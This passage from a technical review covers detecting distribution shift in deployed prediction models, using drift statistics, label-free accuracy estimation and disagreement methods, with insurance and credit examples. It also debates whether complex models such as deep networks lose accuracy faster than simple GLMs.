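The lack of alarms at 500 borrowers is how Lewis's rule should work, since a true value of 0.10 is at the bottom of his range for investigation. Potgieter and colleagues regard it as a failure to detect a moderate shift, but the rule is too lenient only if a shift of that size is costly, which depends on the model and the portfolio.

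Replacing the PSI threshold of 0.25 with a test of statistical significance creates the opposite problem in large samples, where even tiny changes can be significant. In an example by du Pisanie and colleagues, half of a bank's 100,000 customers were men when it built its model, and 50.5% of another 100,000 are men now. Their test gives a p-value of 0.15%, so the bank would conclude that its population is unstable, although the PSI is only 0.0001. Potgieter and colleagues propose choosing a tolerance in advance, such as five percentage points in any category, and testing whether the change exceeds it. The bank then has to decide what size of change matters, because it can't work that out from the 0.25 threshold or a p-value.

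### Comparing whole distributions

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares the distributions of a continuous input in two windows without sorting its values into categories. If 30% of drivers were under 35 in the reference window and 38% are now, the gap between the two cumulative distributions at age 35 is eight percentage points. The test statistic is the largest such gap at any age. A statistic of about 6.1 points is significant at the 5% level with 1,000 drivers in each window, but with 100,000 in each, the threshold falls to about 0.61 points.

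Testing each input separately can miss a change in how inputs combine. Suppose half of an insurer's drivers are young and half of its cars are new. In the reference window, all the young drivers have old cars and all the older drivers have new ones. In the current window, the pairings are reversed. Separate tests find nothing because the shares of young drivers and new cars haven't changed, yet every current customer is of a type that was absent before. Hinder and colleagues point out that people can hardly spot this kind of drift without software.

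Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares whole records. The analyst chooses a function k that measures how similar two records are, then calculates

MMD² = average k(old, old′) + average k(new, new′) − 2 × average k(old, new)

If both windows have the same distribution, the three averages differ only by chance, and MMD² is close to zero. For the drivers and cars above, let k be 1 for identical records and 0 otherwise. Half the pairs within each window match and no pair across the windows does, so MMD² is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0 = 1. In practice, k usually declines smoothly with the distance between records. To check whether a result could be due to chance, the analyst shuffles the "old" and "new" labels many times and recalculates MMD² each time. The amount of computation grows quickly with window size, from about two million similarities for two windows of 1,000 records to about 200 million for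 two windows of 10,000.

An analyst can also train a classifier to tell old records from new ones, using half of each window for training and the other half for testing. If the windows are equally large, test accuracy clearly above 50% means that they differ. In the fleet example, guessing "new" for every equipped car and "old" for every other car would be right for 60% of the new records and 90% of the old ones, or 75% overall. The classifier also ranks records by how typical they are of the new window, which helps the analyst see what has changed. The analyst has to choose the inputs carefully, because a policy number could separate old records from new ones almost perfectly without indicating anything about risk.

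The table shows four measures for the spread of equipment and for the small change in the share of men. Overlap is the sum of the smaller of p and q in each category, and du Pisanie and colleagues recommend it because it is easy to explain.

| Measure | Equipped cars, 10% to 60% | Men, 50% to 50.5% |
|---|---|---|
| PSI | 1.30 | 0.0001 |
| KS distance | 0.50 | 0.005 |
| Overlap | 50% | 99.5% |
| Best possible accuracy in telling old from new | 75% | 50.25% |

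### What Failing Loudly found

Images are harder to compare, because each one consists of hundreds or thousands of pixel values. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) tested which methods detect a shift from the fewest images. They altered test images from two standard collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They added noise, rotated and zoomed the images, removed images of one class, or made tiny changes designed to fool a classifier. They varied the strength of the alteration and the share of images affected.

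Most of the methods compressed each image into a few numbers and then compared those numbers. The table gives the share of shifts that some of the methods detected at the 5% significance level.

| Method | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on the image classifier's output probabilities | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| KS tests on raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Classifier trained to tell old from new | 21% | 51% | 67% |
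| MMD on images compressed by an untrained network | 43% | 61% | not run |

The best method used the probabilities that the monitored model already calculates, one for each of ten classes. Rabanser and colleagues ran a KS test on each probability and raised an alarm if any p-value was below 0.05/10, or 0.005. Dividing the significance level by the number of tests, known as the Bonferroni correction, keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% or less. A company could monitor an existing classifier this way without building anything new. However, the method can miss some shifts because different images can produce the same probabilities.

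Small shifts were hard to detect even with large samples. With 100 images, the best method detected 82% of large shifts and 14% of small ones. With 10,000 images, it detected 54% of the small ones.

Some of the shifts that Rabanser and colleagues detected did no harm. MNIST's training and test images are supposed to have the same distribution, but the sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right. In another collection, the old and new images showed the same objects from different angles, and the classifier performed well on both. To judge whether a shift is harmful, the researchers suggest that a person label the images most typical of the new data and check the model's answers on those. They needed labels for only one in every 100 to 1,000 images. The method still requires some outcomes, which are easier to get for archived images than for loans, where a lender must wait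 for defaults.

Later work has focused on whether a shift is harmful. *Suitability Filter* (2025) notes that earlier approaches needed outcomes or several models to determine this. Rabanser and colleagues also left continuous streams, in which neighbouring records tend to be alike, to future work. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* treats monitoring as a sequential problem and aims to detect harmful shifts quickly while limiting false alarms.

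### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A classifier usually gives each class a probability, and the highest of these is its confidence. If the model is calibrated, its average confidence equals its accuracy. An average confidence of 0.92 over 1,000 predictions would mean that about 920 are correct. An analyst could calculate this estimate on the day the model made the predictions.

Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so the analyst first corrects their confidence using a validation sample, a set of records from the training period with known outcomes. Temperature scaling divides the network's raw scores by a constant T before converting them to probabilities. If the scores for two classes differ by 3, the network's confidence is 95%, and setting T to 2 lowers it to 82%. The analyst chooses the T at which average confidence matches accuracy on the validation sample.

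Difference of confidences (DoC) estimates the change in a model's accuracy using only the change in its average confidence. If validation accuracy was 90% and average confidence has since fallen from 0.95 to 0.89, the estimated accuracy is 84%.

Average thresholded confidence (ATC) estimates a model's accuracy from the share of cases with low confidence. The analyst sets a confidence threshold so that the share of validation cases below it equals the validation error rate. If a model is wrong on 10% of validation cases, and 10% of all validation cases have a confidence below 0.62, the threshold is 0.62. If 18% of this month's cases fall below that threshold, the estimated accuracy is 82%. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) sets the threshold in the same way for a score that combines two models' predictions.

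Confidence-based performance estimation, or CBPE, can estimate other measures too. Suppose a lender's model flags 100 borrowers, each with a default probability of 0.70, and leaves 900 unflagged, each with a probability of 0.05. If those probabilities are right, 70 of the flagged borrowers and 45 of the others should default. The estimated precision is therefore 70%, and the estimated recall is 70 of 115 defaults, or 61%. But if an economic change lowers the flagged borrowers' true default rate to 40%, CBPE will still estimate precision at 70%, because the probabilities come from the outdated model.

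The same problem makes CBPE useless for detecting the effect of the insurer's missing equipment data. An estimate based on the model's own frequencies always predicts an A/E ratio of 1, even when the true ratio is 0.87.

Confidence can also mislead when only the inputs change. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) notes that many calibration methods fail to keep confidence in line with accuracy under distribution shift. It combines confidence with dispersity, which measures how widely the predictions spread across the classes. If a model confidently puts almost every photograph into one class, its low dispersity is a reason to doubt its predictions.

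Rare classes cause further errors in performance estimates. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* that models trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. Rescaling confidence with a single temperature for all classes can match the overall accuracy while increasing the error for a rare disease. Their tool, MOVAL, fits separate parameters for each class and combines several confidence scores. Across six tasks and 6,572 test settings, they report that its estimates had 43% less error than those of earlier methods for real-world classification, and over 50% less for segmentation (outlining objects such as brain lesions in an image). A 43% cut would reduce a typical error of seven percentage points to four.

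Li and colleagues mainly studied changes in how images are acquired, such as when a hospital uses a different scanner. A new scanner doesn't change whether a patient has a lesion. Their results are therefore encouraging for covariate shift but don't show that the estimates would stay accurate under concept drift.

The average error of such estimates also doesn't show whether they are too high or too low. A hospital may waste time on a review if it underestimates its model's accuracy, or leave a bad model in use if it overestimates it. *ODD* (2025) compares average confidence, DoC and ATC with estimates based on disagreement. It therefore also measures how often the estimates are at or below the true accuracy, and how large the overestimates are.

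### Estimating accuracy from disagreement

When two classifiers disagree about a case, at least one is wrong. If they disagree on 20% of new cases, their error rates on those new cases add up to at least 20%, so their average error rate is at least 10%. Low disagreement doesn't show that the error rates are low, since both classifiers may make the same mistakes.

Detectron, a method from 2023, trains additional classifiers to agree with the deployed model on old data and disagree with it on new data, as *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) describes. A classifier can hardly do both if the new cases resemble the old ones. If it succeeds, the training records don't determine the right answer for the new cases, and the deployed model's answer is partly a guess. The method can work with very few cases. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025)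 tests it on samples of 10, 20 and 50 patients, and proposes a different training objective for problems with more than two classes.

Detectron needs the original training data while it monitors, which privacy rules may forbid. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a method that doesn't need that data during monitoring. The last layer of its network produces a range of plausible outputs for each case instead of one. Before deployment, D3M repeatedly takes a batch of held-out records, draws many alternative sets of predictions, and records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the model's main predictions. These recorded rates give a normal range. If the highest rate exceeds 12% in only 5% of those batches, for example, a new batch with a highest rate of 15% triggers an alarm.

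When the data haven't changed, this rule gives a false alarm about 5% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on heart-disease records from different hospitals, two sets of images, and hospital records used to predict death within 14 days. They report that it rarely raised false alarms for harmless shifts and detected harmful ones at rates competitive with standard methods. Their mathematical guarantees for changed data depend on assumptions about the shift and about how outcomes relate to inputs.

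| Method | Assumption about the new data |
|---|---|
| Average confidence | The model's confidence still matches its accuracy |
| DoC | Accuracy falls by as much as average confidence |
| ATC | The share of cases below the threshold still equals the error rate |
| CBPE | The predicted probabilities are still calibrated |
| Disagreement | Where the deployed model fails, other models that fit the old data give different answers |

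Concept drift can violate all of these assumptions without changing any of the estimates. Five models fitted to claims from before automatic braking would predict similar claim frequencies, all of which would now be too high.

### Why inputs alone can't reveal concept drift

Two hypothetical insurers receive identical sets of applications, with the same ages, addresses and car models. Neither records whether a car has driver-assistance equipment. At the first insurer, 10% of cars have it and the claim frequency is 0.0585. At the second, 60% have it and the frequency is 0.051. P(X) is therefore the same for both insurers, but P(Y|X) differs.

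The two insurers are equally likely to receive any given set of applications, so an alarm calculated from applications alone must go off equally often at both. If it goes off in 5% of quarters at the insurer whose model is right, it also goes off in 5% of quarters at the insurer whose model is wrong, which is no better than chance. The same is true of alarms based on predictions, confidence or disagreement, because the software calculates all of these from the applications. More applications or a better algorithm wouldn't help. Distinguishing the two insurers requires claims or some other information about the outcome.

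When interest rates fall, the same income supports a larger mortgage, so a lending model trained when rates were high rejects too many applicants, even if incomes and requested amounts stay the same. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues, 2022) describes how Amazon's monitoring service detected such a change through a change in the model's F score, which combines precision with the share of positive cases the model finds. Calculating the F score requires the true outcomes.

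The same service also monitors how much each input contributes to the predictions. Nigenda and colleagues recommend this as an early signal that needs no outcomes. But while the model stays the same, these contributions can change only if the inputs do, so the two insurers would get the same result here too. The alarm is also fairly insensitive. It goes off only when a score comparing the inputs' current ranking with their ranking in training falls below 0.9. If age, mileage and region contributed 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in training, and age and mileage then swapped places, the score would be 0.91 and the alarm would not go off.

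### When a change in inputs is still a warning

The two insurers are an extreme case. In practice, whatever changes the relation between inputs and outcomes often changes the inputs too. COVID-19, for example, changed the relation between fever and sepsis that the sepsis model relied on, and it also changed the mix of hospital patients. Automatic braking comes with newer cars, so a growing share of recent model years suggests that claims may become less frequent. du Pisanie and colleagues defend stability measures on these grounds, as an early sign that predictions may not match later outcomes.

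The more often an alarm goes off when nothing is wrong, the weaker it is as evidence of harm. Suppose a harmful change occurs in 5% of months, and the alarm goes off in 80% of those months and in 20% of the others. After an alarm, the probability of harm is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.19), or 17%. That justifies investigating the model but not automatically replacing it. If harmful changes did not affect the inputs, the alarm would go off equally often in both kinds of month, and the probability would remain 5%.

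An insurer can also use data from outside its own records to detect shift. HLDI estimates that the national share of vehicles with front automatic braking rose from 8% in 2019 to 28% in 2023. The PSI for that change is 0.30, above the customary alarm level. An insurer could have calculated it before any claims arrived and without knowing which of the cars it insured had the equipment. The national figure doesn't show how much the insurer's own claim frequency would fall, but it does point to a missing rating factor.

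### Alarms in practice

Companies that monitor deployed models report many alarms without any loss of accuracy. In *A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples*, Eck, Kabakci-Zorlu and colleagues (2022) monitored three IBM models that predict how much of each product a shop will sell. One model covered about 332,000 combinations of product and location, and another about 13.5 million. At those sizes, Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distances as small as 0.0033 and 0.0005, respectively, are significant at the 5% level.

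Every KS test that Eck and colleagues report was highly significant, but none was linked to a change in forecast accuracy. On one day, the KS distance for the smaller dataset's predictions was 0.065, about twenty times the threshold for significance, yet they saw no change that mattered to the business. They had hoped to learn whether such alarms precede a decline in accuracy, but they couldn't because the forecasts stayed accurate throughout the monitoring, which covered between one and four weeks of March 2022. The study is good evidence that significance tests are oversensitive on large samples, but it provides little evidence about whether a better-designed alarm could give early warning.

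Testing many inputs produces more false alarms. A team that runs 50 models with 40 inputs each, and tests every input daily at the 5% level, can expect 100 false alarms a day even if nothing has changed. With a Bonferroni correction for each model, it can expect at most 2.5. But the correction only reduces alarms caused by chance. On large samples, many alarms come from real changes that are too small to matter, and a change with a p-value of 10⁻¹⁶ would still trigger an alarm after any reasonable correction.

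Amazon's service tests whether the new data could come from a distribution within a chosen distance of the old one. A user might, for example, ignore any change of less than two percentage points. Nigenda and colleagues prefer distances that non-specialists can understand and adjust. Their account comes from Amazon, which sells the service, so it is better evidence of what goes wrong for customers than of how well the service works.

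Many problems start in the data feed. Nigenda and colleagues mention a measurement that switches from feet to inches, and a lender that makes applicants' age optional, which leaves gaps in a field that was always complete in training. In another example, an upstream program stops converting a category into the columns the model expects. Undoing that software change may be the quickest fix. Almost half of the monitoring service's customers run their own code to prepare or adjust data before or after the analysis, for instance because applications arrive in compressed form.

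A stability index can't distinguish such faults from a real change in customers. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a credit model that treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of high risk. A new lender enters the market and runs a credit check on the whole population for a marketing campaign, which adds one enquiry to everyone's file. The index rises and the model rates many people as riskier, although nobody's finances have changed.

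Simple checks can catch some of these cases before anyone investigates the market. An analyst can check whether the share of missing values has changed, look for impossible values, and see whether the change began on the day of a software release. A mile is about 1.61 kilometres, so if the typical annual mileage in an insurer's records rises by 61% overnight, someone has probably started entering distances in kilometres.

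## Why might a highly adapted deep model be more exposed?

The harm from a shift may depend on the type of model as well as on what has changed. Deep neural networks, which have several layers, can fit historical data more closely than a GLM can, but some of the patterns behind that closer fit may not last.

### The driver-assistance argument

Richman, von Rummell and Wüthrich (2019) apply this concern to motor insurance in *Believing the Bot*. They think data from before driver-assistance tools existed are probably of little use for modelling the current environment. A deep network's representation can fit one dataset so closely that it doesn't carry over to later ones. They therefore call it "fair to assume" that the risk is greater for deep networks than for traditional models.

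Richman and colleagues support this assumption with two examples from image recognition, not with measurements of insurance models. In one, a network that identified dog breeds had learned to associate snow with huskies. In the other, changes too small for a person to see in an image altered a network's answer. Richman and colleagues say it is not entirely clear whether the problem applies directly to actuarial models. A bad pattern would be harder to recognize in a pricing network, because anyone can see that snow isn't part of a dog, but an actuary can't be as sure whether 45-year-olds with diesel cars in small towns should have 8% more claims.

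Driver assistance is not in itself a reason to prefer simple models. In the fleet example, the spread of automatic braking left the predicted claim frequency 15% too high. A GLM and a network fitted to the same claims without equipment data would both have that error. The network can do worse only because of the extra patterns it learned. If the records include equipment, the network may do better, because it can find the larger benefit for young drivers without an analyst adding an interaction term.

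Cohen, Snow and Szpruch (2021), in *Black-box model risk in finance*, make a similar argument about options, which are contracts to buy or sell an asset at an agreed price. They consider handcrafted pricing formulas more robust to biased or outdated data than networks trained on market prices. The comparison with insurance is imperfect because a handcrafted option formula takes its structure from financial theory, whereas an insurance GLM estimates all its coefficients from past claims.

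### Cues that belong to one period

Some patterns hold for a while and then disappear, and testing on a random held-out sample can't reveal them. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks were informative in archived photographs, but they would be missing if the network examined a patient before the doctor did.

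Suppose two models predict a yes-or-no outcome, with both answers equally common. Model A uses a cue that is right 75% of the time in every period. Model B uses a cue that is right 90% of the time in the training period but becomes less accurate afterward.

| Accuracy of the period-specific cue | Model A | Model B | Model B's loss since training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 90% | 0 points |
| 80% | 75% | 80% | 10 points |
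| 75% | 75% | 75% | 15 points |
| 60% | 75% | 60% | 30 points |
| 50% | 75% | 50% | 40 points |

Although model B loses accuracy at every step and model A doesn't, model B remains better until its cue falls below 75%. If the cue weakens by three points a year, that takes five years, so a company that replaces its models every three years should choose model B.

Also giving model B the stable cue would not protect it. If the two cues make errors independently, the most accurate rule in the training period is to follow the 90% cue whenever they disagree, because its odds of being right are 9 to 1, compared with 3 to 1 for the stable cue. Model B would therefore give the same yes-or-no answers as it did without the stable cue.

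The model's confidence would also give little warning of this loss. The combined model is 96% confident when the cues agree and 75% confident when they disagree, which averages 90% in the training period. If the period-specific cue's accuracy falls to 60%, the cues agree less often and average confidence falls to 87%. The model's accuracy falls by 30 points, but a method based on the change in average confidence would estimate a loss of about three points.

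A model with more inputs has more chances to pick up such cues. Fifty inputs form 1,225 pairs, and a flexible network can use any pair without an analyst choosing it. Cohen and colleagues make this point about financial models, where unreasonable relationships are hard to find inside a network.

### Equally good models that later disagree

In the toy example, the training data favour the period-specific cue, so every network trained on them would probably learn it. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure, because the most accurate model for the training period is the wrong one for later use. They are more concerned with underspecification, where a training procedure could return many different models that perform equally well on held-out data from the training period. The models may behave very differently after a shift, and their held-out scores can't be used to choose between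 them.

Suppose in an insurer's old records every large car has a parking camera and no small car does. Cars with both features have 20% fewer claims than other cars, whose claim frequency is 0.060. One model attributes the whole reduction to the camera, another attributes it to size, and a third splits it equally between the two. All three make identical predictions for every car in the records. Then carmakers start fitting cameras to small cars.

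| Model | Large car with camera | Small car without camera | Small car with camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction due to camera | 0.048 | 0.060 | 0.048 |
| Reduction due to size | 0.048 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| Reduction divided equally | 0.048 | 0.060 | 0.054 |

The old claims don't show which prediction for the small car with a camera is right, and more records of the same kind wouldn't help.

D'Amour and colleagues detect underspecification by training the same type of model repeatedly, changing only arbitrary settings such as the random seed that determines a network's starting values. They then compare the models on stress tests, which use altered inputs, particular subgroups or data from a different source. If the training procedure is underspecified, the models' stress test results will vary even though their ordinary test scores match, whereas a structural failure should give all the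 models similar faults. D'Amour and colleagues found such variation in every deep-learning application they studied: computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

GLMs have an advantage here because, as Richman and colleagues explain, fitting one usually has a single best solution, so two analysts who use the same data and factors get the same coefficients. Network training starts from random values and often stops before the fit to the training data is complete, so the result depends partly on the seed. Averaging several networks makes the predictions more stable, but in the camera example the average would fall between 0.048 and 0.060 whatever the true value is.

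Simple models can be underspecified too, and D'Amour and colleagues give examples, including one from medical genomics. A GLM couldn't separate the effects of cameras and size either, but standard GLM software would normally show that the two factors are redundant, whereas a network would train without any warning.

### Predictions outside the training range

Covariate shift can bring in customers unlike any in the training data. Richman and colleagues note that a GLM may still predict well for them if the straight-line relationship it assumes continues to hold. They suggest that a deep network would be riskier because its formula is highly non-linear.

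Suppose an insurer has claims from drivers who cover up to 20,000 miles a year, and its GLM is

ln(μ) = −3.2 + 0.03 × (annual mileage in thousands)

A network agrees with the GLM up to 18,000 miles. Above that there are few records, so chance has a large effect on the network's slope. The table shows predicted claim frequencies if that slope is twice as steep as the GLM's, and if it is flat.

| Annual mileage | GLM | Network with steep slope | Network with flat slope |
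|---|---|---|---|
| 18,000 | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.070 |
| 20,000 | 0.074 | 0.079 | 0.070 |
| 40,000 | 0.135 | 0.262 | 0.070 |

At 20,000 miles, both versions of the network are within about 6% of the GLM, a difference the insurer would struggle to detect with so few claims. At 40,000 miles, one predicts almost twice the GLM's frequency and the other about half.

If people who drive 40,000 miles a year do most of it on motorways, their claim frequency may level off, and the network's flat slope could be closer to the truth than the GLM's. But an actuary can read the GLM's coefficient of 0.03 and judge whether it is plausible for such drivers. To judge the network, the actuary has to check its predictions one mileage at a time, and for different kinds of driver, because its slope may vary between them.

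This mechanism doesn't explain the effect of missing equipment data, because the recorded ages, addresses and mileages can stay within their old ranges while automatic braking becomes more common.

### Correcting a model manually

An actuary who knows that conditions have changed can sometimes correct a GLM before new claims arrive. In an example from Richman and colleagues, an actuary who believes that thieves target certain car models more than the data suggest can edit the relevant coefficients in a GLM but not in a network.

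The hard part of correcting a network's output with a constant multiplier is choosing the constant. Suppose a GLM raises theft frequency by 10% for a certain car, and the actuary believes it should be 30%. Multiplying the prediction for that car by 1.30/1.10, or 1.18, makes that change for every driver. A network might add nothing for the same car in the countryside and 40% in a city. Multiplying its output by 1.18 would raise those effects to 18% and 65%. To get 30% everywhere, the actuary would first have to measure the existing effect in each kind of area, and perhaps for each kind of driver.

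The problem can also affect large GLMs. Richman and colleagues note that some pricing GLMs have more than 50 variables, too many for a person to follow a calculation from start to finish. They describe ways to build prior knowledge into a network, such as connecting the inputs directly to the output, bypassing the hidden layers. They also cite evidence from time-series forecasting that less manual adjustment can improve accuracy. Being able to edit a coefficient helps only if the person editing it knows something that the data don't show.

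Unlike the other mechanisms, this one affects how long an error lasts rather than its initial size. An insurer that spots the effect of automatic braking early can apply an outside estimate to a GLM the same week. But if the insurer can't reliably adjust its neural network, it may have to wait for enough new claims to retrain the network.

### Hand's argument for simple models

The statistician David Hand gave a more general version of the argument before deep learning became common. Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, begins with diminishing returns. Suppose every input has a correlation of τ with the outcome and ρ with every other input. The share of variation in the outcome that d inputs leave unexplained is

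V(d) = 1 − dτ² / (1 + (d − 1)ρ)

If each input has a correlation of 0.5 with the target and with every other input, the first input explains 25% of the variation in the target, the second adds 8%, the third 4% and the fourth 2.5%. Each input is equally informative alone, but the later ones mostly repeat information from the earlier ones.

Hand found a similar pattern when he compared linear discriminant analysis, a simple classifier from 1936, with the best published result on each of ten standard datasets. The simple method achieved 85% to 100% of the best result's improvement over always guessing the most common class.

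His second premise is that the broad features of a population are more likely to last than the fine ones. A complex model's extra accuracy comes mainly from the fine features, so that extra accuracy is most at risk when the population changes. In his bank loan example, a decision tree's lead over the linear method faded with time. He extends the argument to changes in what a model is supposed to predict. For example, a lender that defines default as three months of missed payments may later decide that four months is more useful.

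The complex model can lose its advantage without becoming worse than the simple model. Suppose the true claim frequency is s + c × g, where s is a broad pattern and g is a fine pattern that averages zero and is uncorrelated with s. In the training period c is 1, and later it shrinks. A model that predicts s + k × g has an average squared error of (k − c)² × v beyond chance variation, where v is the variance of g. The value of k is 0 for the simple model, which ignores the fine pattern, and 1 for the complex model, which uses it in full.

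| What remains of the fine pattern (c) | Simple model (k = 0) | Half weight (k = 0.5) | Complex model (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it (1) | v | 0.25v | 0 |
| Half (0.5) | 0.25v | 0 | 0.25v |
| None (0) | 0 | 0.25v | v |
| Reversed (−1) | v | 2.25v | 4v |

The complex model stays more accurate than the simple one until the fine pattern has lost half its strength. For Hand's argument to hold, fine patterns must lose more than half their strength while the model is in use; being less stable than broad patterns isn't enough. If a pattern reverses, though, the complex model's additional error is four times the simple model's.

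### Replies to Hand

In *Comment*, Friedman (2006) disputes Hand's claims that complex models have only a small advantage and that simple models are more robust. On one of Hand's datasets, the simple method was wrong in 8.3% of cases and the best method in 1.4%. Always guessing the most common class is wrong in 76% of cases, so Hand credits the simple method with 91% of the best method's improvement over guessing. Friedman points out that the simple method makes nearly six times as many errors as the best one. If a program that reads postcodes makes twice as many errors, the post office pays twice as much to deal with misdirected mail.

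Friedman replies that an analyst who expects drift can choose a complex method and regularize it heavily, which limits how closely the model fits its training data. Most modern methods have a setting for this, ranging from a nearly perfect fit to a single prediction for everyone. Friedman sees no general reason why a heavily regularized complex method should be less robust than an old method that happens to be simple. He adds that cross-validation will choose too little regularization if the population is going to change.

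In the table, regularization corresponds to choosing k. Cross-validation on old data would give a value near 1, since the fine pattern is intact there. If the analyst is unsure how much of the pattern will remain, the best k is the expected value of c. If the analyst knows only that c will be between 0 and 1, choosing 0.5 would limit the additional error to 0.25v, whereas with a k of 0 or 1 the additional error could be as large as v.

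Hand (2006), in *Rejoinder*, accepts heavier regularization as a remedy when an analyst expects drift. But if the analyst has no idea how much is needed, Hand sees no reason to expect a heavily regularized modern method to do better than a simple old one. The table partly supports Friedman here, because ignoring the fine pattern is also a guess about c, and an extreme one. Hand's stronger point is that, in practice, an analyst who doesn't suspect drift will use the standard settings, which assume there is none.

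Stine (2006), in *Comment*, shows that diminishing returns are not inevitable. He constructs four inputs whose errors cancel when all four are added. The first explains 3% of the variation, two explain 11%, three explain 24% and all four explain 100%. Stine admits that the example is artificial, but so is Hand's example of equally correlated inputs. Holte (2006), in *Elaboration on Two Points*, supports Hand with results for decision trees on 15 datasets. On four of them, however, a second level of questions improved accuracy more than the first did.

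Stine also asks for real cases in which complex models failed, and describes a disappointing project of his own. He helped a company predict which job applicants would succeed. It took two years to find out which employees had done well, and by then the economy and the applicants had changed. The company had also redesigned its application form to emphasize the questions that the model used, so the answers probably no longer meant the same thing. Stine doubts that any model would have worked under these conditions. If he is right, the case is evidence that drift can do harm, but not that simple models handle it better.

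Gayler (2006) reports in *Comment* that lenders had reached Hand's conclusion through experience. The oldest records behind a credit model are commonly three years old when the lender starts using it, and the model often stays in use for another three. Credit modellers therefore tend to avoid interactions unless they can explain why an interaction should last, because they believe interactions are less stable than the separate effects of each input. Gayler presents this difference in stability as a belief, not a measured result. Automatic braking is a partial counterexample because it changes the overall claim frequency and the effect of age, and even a simple model relies on both.

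Analysts can prepare for some kinds of change without a general preference for simpler models. Holte describes a method that compares two classifiers for every possible mix of outcomes and every relative weighting of errors. This covers label shift, so an analyst can work out in advance when the complex model would stop outperforming the simpler one. Holte acknowledges that the method doesn't cover changes in the inputs typical of each outcome.

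### A bound on the error after a shift

Learning theory offers a more formal way to compare simple and complex models. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derive an upper limit on a classifier's error in new conditions. With unlimited data, it is

ε_new(h) ≤ ε_old(h) + D + λ

The classifier h comes from a class of models, such as all linear classifiers. The first term, ε_old(h), is the error rate of h in the old conditions.

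D measures the shift in inputs by its effect on how often models in the class disagree. Each pair of models has a rate of disagreement on the old inputs and a rate on the new ones, and D is the largest difference between these two rates for any pair. It is half of what Ben-David and colleagues call the divergence.

λ is the joint error, the lowest sum of old and new error rates that any single model in the class can achieve. If λ is large, no model in the class works well in both conditions.

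Under these definitions, adding models to a class can raise D but can't lower it, because there are more pairs to compare. The richer class also has more candidates for the best single model, so λ can fall but can't rise. The numbers below are hypothetical.

| | Simple class | Rich class, small D | Rich class, large D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old error | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
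| λ | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Upper limit on new error | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.52 |

For example, suppose risk falls with age among younger drivers and rises again among older ones. A straight line may fit old records of drivers aged 25 to 60 but fail when drivers over 75 join the portfolio. A richer class contains a curve that fits drivers of all ages, which lowers λ, but it also contains many curves that agree up to age 60 and diverge afterwards, which raises D. Training on the old records may not find the curve that also fits the older drivers.

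A richer model class doesn't always reduce λ. If the inputs stay the same, D is zero, but if every label reverses, a model that was wrong 10% of the time is now wrong 90% of the time. The two error rates add up to 1 for every model, so λ is 1 however rich the class is.

The formula also gives only an upper limit on error, and a model with a higher limit can have a lower error. For large models, the limit may be too high to be informative. With finite data, it includes a further term that grows with the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that models in the class can label in every possible way. If an analyst estimates D from 100,000 records in each period and wants 95% confidence, this term is about 0.20 for a VC dimension of 10 and about 1.98 for a VC dimension of 1,000, which makes the second limit useless because an error rate can't exceed 1.

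### Does a larger model make things worse?

In theory, a larger model can be more or less robust to distribution shift, depending on the conditions. *Overparameterization Improves Robustness to Covariate Shift in High Dimensions* (Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington, 2021) analyses a simplified network whose first layer is random and fixed, so that training adjusts only the last layer. It finds that models with many more parameters than training records are more robust to covariate shift. This result assumes that the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same, so the model has no misleading cue to learn. Additional random features can also make its predictions less sensitive to noise in the training data.

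*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) studies data in which a cue is right for most records and wrong for a minority. Giving the minority more weight in training should discourage a model from relying on the cue. This works for small models, but very large ones make more errors than small ones on new cases from the minority.

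The cues from the toy example can show why. Among 1,000 training records, the period-specific cue is right for 900 and wrong for 100, and the stable cue is right for 75% of each group. The analyst gives the two groups equal total weight.

| Cue | Weighted accuracy without memorizing | Exceptions to memorize for a perfect fit |
|---|---|---|
| Stable cue | 75% | 250 |
| Period-specific cue | 50% | 100 |

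A small model can't memorize records, so it does better with the stable cue. A very large model can fit every record perfectly with either cue, so the weights make almost no difference. Training tends to find the solution that needs less memorizing, which is to rely on the period-specific cue and memorize the 100 exceptions. The model then gets new cases wrong when the cue is wrong, because it hasn't memorized them.

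Whether a larger model helps therefore depends on whether the training data contain a strong but unreliable cue, how few records contradict it, and whether the model is large enough to memorize those records. It also depends on the measure of success. Sagawa and colleagues focus on errors in the worst-affected group, and a larger model can make more errors in that group while its average accuracy improves.

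Most pricing networks are probably too small for either result to apply directly. The network that Richman and colleagues fitted to French motor claims has five layers of 32 units, by a rough count several thousand weights for several hundred thousand policies. Insurers also have little reason to fit every record perfectly, because whether a driver has a claim in a given year is mostly chance. A network of this size can still learn a cue that holds in only one period, but it would do so because the cue improved its predictions at the time, not because it had memorized the exceptions.

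## Do complex models in fact decay faster than simple ones?

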